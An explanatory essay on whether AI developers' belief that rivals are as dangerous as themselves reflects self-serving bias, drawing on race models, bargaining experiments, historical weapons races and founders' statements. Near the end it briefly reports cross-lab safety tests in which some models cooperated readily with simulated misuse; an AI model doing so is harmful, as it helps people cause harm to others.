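# Self-serving bias and the belief that rival AI developers are as dangerous as oneself

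## The claim that rivals are as dangerous as oneself

Self-serving bias is the tendency to reach judgements that favour oneself. It can affect how a company building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems judges whether a competitor's system is more likely than its own to end in disaster. A company that believes its competitors are at least as dangerous as itself can fear a disaster and still conclude that it should hurry.

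In an AI race, developers gain from having the most capable AI first and can move faster by taking less care, for example by testing for less time before release or having fewer researchers work on how to keep a system under control. The prize might be money, power, or staying in business. Unlike a race to market with a new phone, an AI race could cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster from AI that harms every developer and everyone else, whoever caused it. A careful company's precautions do not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a careless one.

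*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such races as starting when one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner. The others feel pressure to match it, and all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while holding roughly the same places in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, and loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winning team's AI then has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes a term for how much a team minds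 losing, called enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In that model, only the winner's AI can do harm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a danger that can come from any developer. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what every lab had at stake, but each lab weighs only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In Gan's starting scenario, three racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions rather than estimates. The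 labs in the model race even though they see the danger correctly.

### The risk a developer runs and the risk it expects

Accepted risk is the probability of catastrophe that a developer is willing to take with its own system. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, it is the 1 − *s* that a team chooses. Perceived rival risk is a developer's estimate of the chance that a competitor's system causes a catastrophe, which may differ from the true chance. Baseline risk is the risk a developer expects from all its competitors together, regardless of what it does itself.

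Suppose a developer has two competitors, expects both to finish their systems, and gives each system an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Perceived rival risk is then 10 percent for each competitor, and the baseline risk that at least one of their systems causes a catastrophe is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the developer accepts a 5 percent risk from its own system, the total risk is about 23 percent. Its marginal risk, the part its own system adds to the baseline, is about 4 percentage points, which looks small compared with 19.

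If the developer has misjudged its competitors and the true chance is 2 percent for each, the real baseline is about 4 percent, and the developer's own 5 percent more than doubles it. The developer's system is the same in both cases, but the wrong estimate of its competitors made its large share of the danger look small.

Driving is the standard everyday example of how such an estimate can favour the person making it. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked people to compare themselves with the other drivers in their group, and a majority rated themselves more skilful and less risky than the group's average driver. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the result held up in a close, preregistered replication with 1,203 participants. More than half of a group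 cannot be above its median, so some of these drivers must be wrong, provided they all mean the same thing by good driving.

People in such a study can weigh the evidence unevenly without lying about what they believe. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed experiments on a related bias, in which negotiators judge whatever suits them to be fair, and traced it to selective evaluation of information.

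### Shulman's statement of the claim

The clearest statement of how this bias might work in an AI race is a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which Nate Sharpe posted in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Sharpe defined AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain, and argued that humanity could choose not to build it until it was far more confident that AGI would be safe. He also described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately agree that racing ahead is madness, yet nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others surge forward. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, disputed this and attributed the apparent race to differing estimates of risk and benefit.

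Carl Shulman, who co-developed the 2013 model, answered Barnett by describing the motive he sees. A developer reasons that "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way", so it doesn't care whose system did it. It also believes that its competitors are "similarly or more dangerous than me", and Shulman adds in brackets that self-serving bias plays a part in this belief. Control over powerful AI would bring very large gains, but only a fast developer can have them. The developer therefore accepts a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins, in exchange for a better chance of winning.

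The gains Shulman has in mind are both commercial and political. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every customer while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent, so it has to keep up to survive. Some leaders also distrust their rivals and fear what those rivals would do with immense power, and governments fear the same of one another. A developer can follow this reasoning without being greedy or indifferent to the danger.

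Shulman's claim is about how much extra risk competition adds to a project that developers want to carry out anyway. He thinks most AI companies would not want a permanent global ban even if competition vanished, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the downsides. But he thinks that without competition, most leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they came close to it.

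Shulman's comment is weak evidence. It is the considered opinion of someone who had worked on the problem for more than a decade, but he cites no survey of developers or internal documents. He says, with suitable caution, that the dynamic "looks to apply" to company leaders who warn of extinction while rushing forward. He mentions self-serving bias only in passing and offers no support for that remark there.

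The comment also conflates three things that can occur separately. One is a company's belief about its rivals. A company may hold this belief without ever acting on it, for instance because cutting corners would not make it any faster.

The baseline level of risk can also rise step by step. When several developers each accept a little more risk, each faces more dangerous competitors, and a further small step again looks minor by comparison. Shulman thinks this can carry an industry to levels of risk that the labs themselves regard as very high. The 2013 paper by Armstrong and colleagues already described this mechanism as a ratchet effect, in which every team repeatedly trims its precautions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The mechanism does not require teams to misjudge their rivals. Laboratory evidence is consistent with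 this, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices and leaned towards the unsafe option when they were behind. The ratchet effect can therefore occur even among people who judge one another accurately, but if they also overrate one another's dangerousness, each step becomes easier to justify.

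The last effect comes from differences between developers' estimates of how dangerous the technology is. If three developers put the chance of catastrophe from a hasty project at 1, 10 and 20 percent, the one at 1 percent hurries because it sees little to fear. It is the least worried developer, meaning the one with the lowest estimate of the danger or the weakest aversion to it relative to the prize. Its haste becomes part of the baseline for the other two, though it may have no opinion about whether its rivals are careful. In Shulman's account, such a player raises the baseline "spontaneously", before any developer has reacted to another.

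### When the belief is true

A developer that thinks a rival is more dangerous than itself may be right. Companies differ in how long they test their systems and how well they guard them, and there is no reason the more careful ones would not notice. A mistaken belief counts as self-serving bias only if the error favours the believer. For example, a developer may overrate its own care or underrate its rival's. A developer that underrates the danger of all AI equally, including its own, is making a different mistake, which does not change how it ranks against its competitors.

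An observer can easily mistake a true belief for a biased one, such as a driver's belief that they are safer than average. Most drivers have no accidents in a given period, but a few have several, which raises the mean. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* gives examples of data sets in which about 70 to 90 percent of drivers are safer than the mean. The same could be true of AI developers. If four developers each run a 5 percent risk and a fifth runs a 40 percent risk, the mean is 12 percent, and four of the five are correct to call themselves safer than average.

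Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) point out that most people can truly be above average if each defines the quality differently. Drivers in a large city and drivers in the country face different demands and learn different standards of good driving. One AI company might likewise define safety as long testing before release, and another as preventing the theft of its models. Each could then be the safest company by its own standard. Even so, Dunning had argued in earlier work that self-serving definitions of excellence can have many harmful consequences.

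Shulman's condition that rivals be "similarly or more dangerous" is weak. If all developers are equally dangerous, every one of them can believe this about its rivals and be right, so finding the belief at every company in the race would not show that any company was biased. But if two developers, using the same measure, each insist that the other is *more* dangerous, at least one of them must be wrong. Determining which would require knowing the true risks, and nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe from a system that does not yet exist.

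### As dangerous, or more dangerous

The two halves of "similarly or more" also play different roles in the argument. Suppose that the first system built determines the outcome, as in the 2013 model, and that a developer estimates a 10 percent chance that its own system would cause a catastrophe. If it estimates a 2 percent chance for its rival's system, it has a strong reason to hold back and let the rival win. That reason disappears if it estimates 10 percent for the rival's system too, because losing would no longer make anyone safer.

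However, believing that a rival's system is as dangerous as its own does not alone give a developer a reason to race. If the developer also has nothing to gain from being first, it does best to make its own system safer and accept that it may lose. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where no team knows anyone's capabilities, every team takes full precautions when enmity is zero. The motive to race has to come from the prize for winning, and the belief in equal danger only removes a reason to hold back.

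If a developer instead puts its rival's risk of causing a catastrophe at 30 percent, winning seems to be a way to prevent one, and even a developer with no interest in money or power would have a reason to hurry. It could raise its own accepted risk from 10 to 15 percent to go faster and sincerely believe this was responsible. This reasoning assumes that winning stops the rival's system from doing harm. Winning does not do that in Gan's model, where the danger from every lab counts no matter which lab wins, and the rivals' danger reduces a lab's prospects by the same factor at any speed the lab chooses. If a lab in that model came to believe its rivals were less safe, but expected them to keep the same pace, it would have no new reason to go faster.

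## Why people judge rivals more harshly than themselves

The experiments relevant to Shulman's remark about self-serving bias used students, lawyers and married couples, not AI developers, but they show how people could come to believe that their rivals are at least as dangerous as themselves. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of their own side, rate themselves as more moral than others, and expect others to be selfish or competitive. These tendencies may lead to different beliefs, and some are much better supported than others.

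### One court file, two predictions

In 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 160 students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 after a car ran into the motorcycle from behind at a dangerous junction. No witness had seen the collision. The researchers randomly assigned each student to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and asked them to predict what a judge who had read the same papers would award. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) recount the results in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted $14,527 more on average than students playing the driver, a difference of nearly half the $30,560 award. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

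The further apart two opponents' predictions of the court's decision were, the more likely their negotiations were to fail. That doesn't prove bias caused the failures, because a stubborn person might both expect a good result in court and refuse to compromise.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) dealt with this problem by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the 27-page case file. Others learned them only after reading the file, predicting the judge's award and judging what would be fair. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rest of the procedure. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, with a round of sealed bids every five minutes, and each round without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they never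 agreed, the judge's award applied. Participants received a dollar for every $10,000 they got or kept, plus a dollar if they had predicted the award to within $5,000.

When participants knew their roles before reading, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,500 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle. The $7,000 gap was presumably due to chance, since these participants made their predictions before they had a side to favour. Autor points out that once the analysis accounts for how differently the two sides saw the case, the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter. This is what one would expect if knowing their roles made pairs less likely to settle by distorting how they read the file.

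The effect on settlement may be much smaller than these figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments again accounted for the difference. But the difference was substantially smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication successful, though a more cautious reading is that it reproduced the direction of the original result but not its size.

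The evidence that a role changes people's predictions is firmer than the evidence that it ruins their negotiations. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the motorcycle case again with business students. In the group that got no help correcting the bias, the two sides' predictions were $21,783 apart. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found a similar bias among 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, each as counsel for one side or as a justice. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Over 50 percent of those who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20 percent of those who argued for the respondent, and the justices fell in between.

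The instructor assigned the roles without regard to the students' beliefs, so the groups should have made similar predictions. The gap therefore shows a bias, although Spamann notes that only one side may have been biased.

### Whether the bias needs a motive

Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", which suggests that people believe what suits them, because other experimenters had found that the distortion persists after people give up the role and have nothing more to gain from it. This finding fits a different explanation, that people who build a case for one side gradually interpret the evidence to fit it and then find it hard to see the evidence any other way.

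Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to remove the distortion either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students played prosecutors or defence counsel and could earn 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling. The students' predictions still favoured their own side. If they had been posturing, the money should have changed their answers.

AI developers could therefore have this bias without greed, or even much desire to win. A researcher who spends years defending one company's approach to safety might come to overrate it just from arguing for it so often, and could then sincerely say that the company's rivals are less careful.

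The bias is also stronger in some people than in others. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 students at twelve American law schools and measured each student's need for closure, meaning a preference for a clear answer over an ambiguous one. Students with a high need for closure were more biased towards the side they represented. A laboratory average is therefore a poor guide to how biased any particular chief executive is.

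A larger obstacle to applying these results to an AI race is that both sides in the laboratory had the same file. The evidence about an AI system's safety must be at least as ambiguous as the case the experimenters deliberately chose, but rival developers don't all see the same evidence. A developer knows its own internal test results, the objections its staff raised and the fixes they made, while it may know little about a rival beyond what the rival publishes. Two perfectly fair-minded developers could therefore rate each other differently from how they rate themselves.

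### More honest than the average person

The court experiments concern how people judge the strength of a claim. An AI developer's view of its rivals also depends on how it judges their character, such as whether their leaders would delay a profitable release if a safety test went badly.

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser, Sedikides and Alicke, 2020) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their typical peer, which psychologists regard as a fairly large effect. There was little sign that journals had inflated it by publishing only positive results. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities. If the same holds in AI companies, their leaders may rate themselves further above their rivals on responsibility than on engineering skill.

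As with drivers, some of these people are right. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) tried to separate the part of the effect that people could justify from the part they could not. Their 270 participants rated themselves and the average person on moral traits such as honesty, and on traits related to competence and sociability. Someone who has good evidence of their own honesty, and hardly any of a stranger's, can reasonably rate the stranger closer to the middle. Tappin and McKay allowed for such differences and counted only the remainder as irrational. Virtually every participant had an irrational remainder for the moral traits, and it was larger than the remainder for competence or sociability, in both absolute and relative terms.

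This is about the best available evidence for the "more dangerous than me" half of the belief. However, the participants compared themselves with an abstract "average person". *Personal Contact, Individuation, and the Better-Than-Average Effect* (Alicke et al., 1995) found that people favour themselves less when the comparison is with a real individual. The heads of the leading AI companies know a good deal about one another, and several have worked together, which should shrink the effect unless they parted on bad terms.

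### Expecting others to be selfish

A developer may also distrust its rivals because it assumes they act from self-interest. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) named this habit "naive cynicism". They asked married people how much responsibility they bore for good and bad things in the marriage, such as resolving conflicts and causing arguments, and how much their spouses would claim. People expected their spouses to take too much credit for the good things and too little blame for the bad, but the spouses claimed about as much responsibility for the bad things as for the good ones.

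When Babcock and colleagues told people about self-serving bias before a negotiation, the participants expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An AI company might similarly dismiss a rival's safety report as marketing while taking its own at face value, even though its own staff wrote under similar commercial pressure.

In *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, Kaplan and Ruffle found very limited support for a self-serving bias in what people believe about other people's rationality. They argue that most earlier experiments confused the bias with strategy, since a negotiator who makes a high demand may just be bargaining, and they designed their experiment to rule this out. Their objection applies less to Spamann's students, who gave their predictions anonymously after the argument was over and had nothing left to bargain for.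 But an AI developer assessing a rival is doing something closer to judging a person's rationality than to valuing a damaged motorcycle, so Kaplan and Ruffle's result deserves some weight.

### Competitors who see only competitors

In *Social Interaction Basis of Cooperators' and Competitors' Beliefs About Others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) studied how people's own intentions affect what they believe about an opponent. Participants stated whether they meant to cooperate or compete, then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both lose if both act selfishly.

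Participants who meant to cooperate kept cooperating with other cooperators, but soon began to compete in self-defence when paired with a competitor. Competitors therefore met competitive behaviour from nearly everyone and concluded that nearly everyone was competitive by nature. Cooperators had seen both kinds of behaviour, so they knew that people vary. Later studies have not always found this pattern, and in some of them cooperators also overestimated how many people resemble them.

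The competitors in this experiment saw correctly what their partners did but mistook the reason, because they overlooked their own part in provoking it. In an AI race, a company that cuts its testing time might see its rivals do the same a few months later and take this as proof that those rivals had always been reckless.

A similar thing can happen in police interviews. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which participants questioned suspects about a mock theft. The experimenters told some interrogators that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that only 20 percent were. Those who expected guilt were more likely to judge their suspects guilty. Their suspects also appeared more defensive to outside observers, who judged 40 percent of them guilty, compared with 30 percent of the other interrogators' suspects. This last difference was not significant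 at the 5 percent level, so it is only suggestive. If it is real, an expectation of guilt can alter the evidence that third parties see, and they may then confirm the suspicion in good faith.

### Projection and self-enhancement

These habits fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. Projection is the assumption that others are like oneself, and it leads people to believe that rivals are *as* dangerous as they are themselves. Self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself too favourably, instead makes rivals seem *more* dangerous.

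*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports the best-known demonstration of projection, though it did not involve rivals. The experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Whether they agreed or refused, students tended to think most others would make the same choice. Those who agreed thought that 62 percent of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused thought that only 33 percent would.

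The example below uses invented figures for the risk of catastrophe from a developer's own system and from its rival's.

| Developer's true risk | Rival's true risk | Habit | What the developer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Projection | Both run 10% |
| 2% | 10% | Projection | Both run 2% |
| 10% | 10% | Self-enhancement | Own risk 5%, rival's 10% |
| 10% | 10% | Both habits | Both run 5% |

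In the first row, projection keeps the developer from seeing its reason to let its safer rival win. In the second row, it makes a careful developer trust a careless rival too much. So projection makes a rival seem more dangerous only when the developer judging it is the more dangerous of the two. If Kelley and Stahelski's result carries over to AI developers, careless developers would project more than careful ones, because they would see all their rivals as careless while careful developers would see a mixture.

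Self-enhancement does not require any such condition. It can lead any developer to overrate itself, even the safest in the industry. In the last row, though, the developer underrates its own risk and then assumes the same low figure for its rival. It ends up too relaxed about both systems and does not believe that the rival is worse.

Projection is also easier to defend than self-enhancement. The leading AI companies hire from the same pool, use similar methods and face similar investors, so what one company would do under pressure is evidence of what the others would do. A company that knows it would cut corners to avoid losing has some reason to expect the same from its competitors. The company is wrong to reason this way only if it gives its own case too much weight and ignores evidence that its competitors are different. Self-enhancement has no similar justification once differences in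 information are accounted for.

### Two races against a misjudged rival

States have misjudged dangerous rivals in earlier races, and historians have since been able to check what the rivals were doing.

The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, when chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and control of the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But as Mark Walker shows in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army concluded in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The German project stayed at laboratory scale and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, while the American one eventually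 employed more than 100,000 people.

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had made little progress toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards because his reason for joining no longer existed. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945. The project continued despite the discovery because by then it had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

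The Allies could have overrated Germany's progress toward a bomb without any self-serving bias, since they had little information and good reason to prepare for a nuclear-armed Hitler. The bias is easier to see on the German side. British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. They had assumed that they were ahead, and some at first refused to believe the news.

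The second case is closer to Shulman's claim. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Many who worked in it believed that the Americans had a hidden programme too. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he inspected American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found no such programme.

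Soviet officials who were secretly breaking a treaty assumed that the other side was breaking it too. This looks like projection, but there are other explanations. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American weapons programme. If so, some Soviet officials believed in the hidden weapons because they had been given fake evidence. The belief was also convenient for leaders who had to justify their own illegal programme to its staff, and it is hard to know how many of them thought it was true.

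Two cases are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, and they are not a random sample, because races in which a state judged its rival correctly are less memorable.

### From students to companies

Experience does not seem to make lawyers less overconfident. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants had turned down a settlement that was better than what they got in court. Defendants made this mistake less often, but it cost them an average of $1.14 million, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. A lawyer's years of practice made no difference to how often this happened. These figures exaggerate the problem because they leave out disputes that ended in a sensible settlement.

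*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) asked a broad sample of American lawyers to predict their chances of achieving their goals in real cases. According to Spamann, the lawyers' predictions leaned towards their own side. He adds that, unlike participants in experiments, lawyers choose whom to work for, so some may have taken a case because they already thought it was strong.

Self-serving bias is especially hard to measure at AI companies because employees choose where to work partly by which company they trust. A researcher who thinks one company is reckless will probably go to work for another, so each company would fill up with people who consider it the safest, even if nobody changed their mind after joining. If a survey found that employees everywhere trust their own employer most, the result could be due to this sorting, to bias, or to both.

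Professional training in objectivity may not help much either. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) tested whether people can represent one party and still judge impartially, and one of its experiments used participants from a major accounting firm. Affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

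The bias may also vary by culture. Simply Psychology's *Self-Serving Bias* summarises a 2004 meta-analysis of 266 studies on a related habit, in which people credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. The habit was weaker in Asian samples. Some leading AI developers are Chinese, so results from American students may overstate how biased those developers are. But taking credit for a good exam result differs from judging a foreign competitor, and people who are modest about themselves may still be proud of their company or country.

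An organisation can also correct errors that an individual would not notice, if it employs people to study its competitors or rewards staff who disagree with the leadership. But in a field study that Babcock and Loewenstein review, Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards each tended to pick comparison districts that favoured their own case, even though both sides had experienced negotiators and public data on what other districts paid. An AI company that measures itself against its rivals is just as free to choose the comparison.

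## What AI developers say about one another's safety

Several founders of leading AI companies have said, both in private emails and in public, that they started their companies partly because they did not trust whoever was ahead. This is direct evidence that developers hold something like the belief Shulman describes. Showing that the belief is biased is much harder, because some of these founders may have been right.

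### Why the founders started their companies

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a reaction to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In another email, from early 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

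By September 2017, OpenAI's founders had begun to suspect one another. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him become a dictator too.

These emails mostly express fear about who would hold power. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues this is enmity, and a founder could feel it towards a rival whose engineers were perfectly careful. Musk seems to have feared a catastrophe from Google's AI as well. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It on why companies build AI that they consider deadly, recounts his quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. When Musk objected that machines might destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over digital life.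 If Page meant it, Musk had good reason to think that Google's leadership was careless about human extinction. But the story favours Musk, who has often told it himself.

The emails are better evidence than a press release because their writers were not addressing the public, but the writers still had their own interests. In 2015 Altman was trying to get Musk interested in a new project, and Musk was very rich and well known to fear Google.

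A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, the founders say they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, and they believe this requires building advanced models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. This argument does not depend on competitors being careless.

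In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should think and behave. In it, the company describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to "developers less focused on safety".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a similar reason with a different rival in mind. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks that a careful builder makes a large difference. Otherwise, it would hardly matter which company was ahead. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the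 danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

Anthropic said in a June 2026 post that slowing down would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Olson cites the post in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* and calls this reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. It isn't really circular, because it would fail if the companies behind Anthropic were just as cautious as Anthropic. The charge that it is unfalsifiable is stronger, because outsiders have no good way to check how cautious each company is, and Anthropic's own view of the matter supports what it wants to do.

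Some developers give a reason for building AI that doesn't involve comparing themselves with rivals. In 2025 Musk, who had by then started his own AI company, said that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His reason rests on a baseline risk that he takes to be outside his control, and a person could accept it while thinking himself no safer than anyone else. The newsletter Obsolete describes the usual reasoning inside AI labs as combining this belief with a comparison, in which someone else will build the technology anyway and will do it "less responsibly, of course".

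OpenAI's founders and Anthropic's founders could both have been right, the former that they were more careful than Google and the latter that they were more careful than OpenAI, but each group still added another competitor to the race. The feared rival has changed from Google to OpenAI to China, but developers still conclude that they must build AI themselves. *Making Sense of the Death Race* treats the appeal to China as a later justification, since OpenAI's founders did not use it at the start. That may be so, but Chinese companies were also much weaker competitors in 2015.

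### Two people who left Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year from OpenAI. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his public statement. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they felt they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

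Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts earnest, but he concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On his account, Anthropic's staff could be right that their company takes the danger more seriously than OpenAI does and still be wrong to think that this makes it safe enough to go ahead. He gave few details, and Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that he had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices.

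Shaya Zarkesh led an internal infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before he wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; published 26 November, updated 1 December). He thinks the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good was sincere. But he argues that it gives people a strong altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see faster progress as desirable. *Core Views on AI Safety* supports his account of the middle stage, since Anthropic wrote there that it did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress.

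News coverage has made Zarkesh's premise sound more extreme. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, describes Anthropic as believing it is the *only* lab that will take the right precautions. Coxon said something close to that, but Zarkesh's argument requires only the milder claim that Anthropic is better than the others. That claim is also easier to defend, so a company could follow this path without believing anything an outsider would find absurd.

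In Shulman's comment, the belief about rivals leads to the decision to race. Zarkesh thinks the decision also sustains the belief. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by its distrust of other developers, so its acceleration would be harder to defend if it viewed them more charitably. He worries that this gives the company "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view" of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. He thinks individuals feel this incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

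If Zarkesh is right, distrust of rivals should grow as a company speeds up, even when the rivals have not changed. Nobody has tested this. His evidence is his own experience, and he admits he did not fully see his motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* gives a later passage in Chinese, in which he says OpenAI had truly frightened him because it seemed hasty and not serious enough about some risks. He now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Altman.

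His change of mind is weak evidence that the earlier view was biased. It followed three months in which he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and staff at other labs, and the lab staff have their own reasons to make a good impression. Someone who has resigned also has a decision to justify. Even if every employee at Anthropic found it convenient to distrust OpenAI, OpenAI might still deserve it. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites.

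### What OpenAI and Anthropic say when asked, and when they test

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to developing AI was safe. "I don't know," he said, "and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." According to TheWrap, he also said that a race in "the fog of war" was bad and called for shared safety standards.

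Taken at face value, Altman's answer means that he did not know. He did not claim to be safer than Anthropic, so the answer is not an example of a developer rating itself too highly. It is also what one would expect if rivals cannot see one another's internal tests. But the answer was convenient too. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to contain experimental AI systems, which OpenAI disputes. If Altman had judged Anthropic harshly, critics could easily have pointed to the lawsuit. Declining to vouch for Anthropic just before its stock market debut could do the company some damage without accusing it of anything.

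Altman was harsher in February 2026, after Anthropic ran television ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. He called Anthropic an "authoritarian company" on X and warned of a dark path. As in the emails of 2015 to 2017, the complaint was mostly about control rather than carelessness.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic's researchers concluded that two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in simulated settings. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse.

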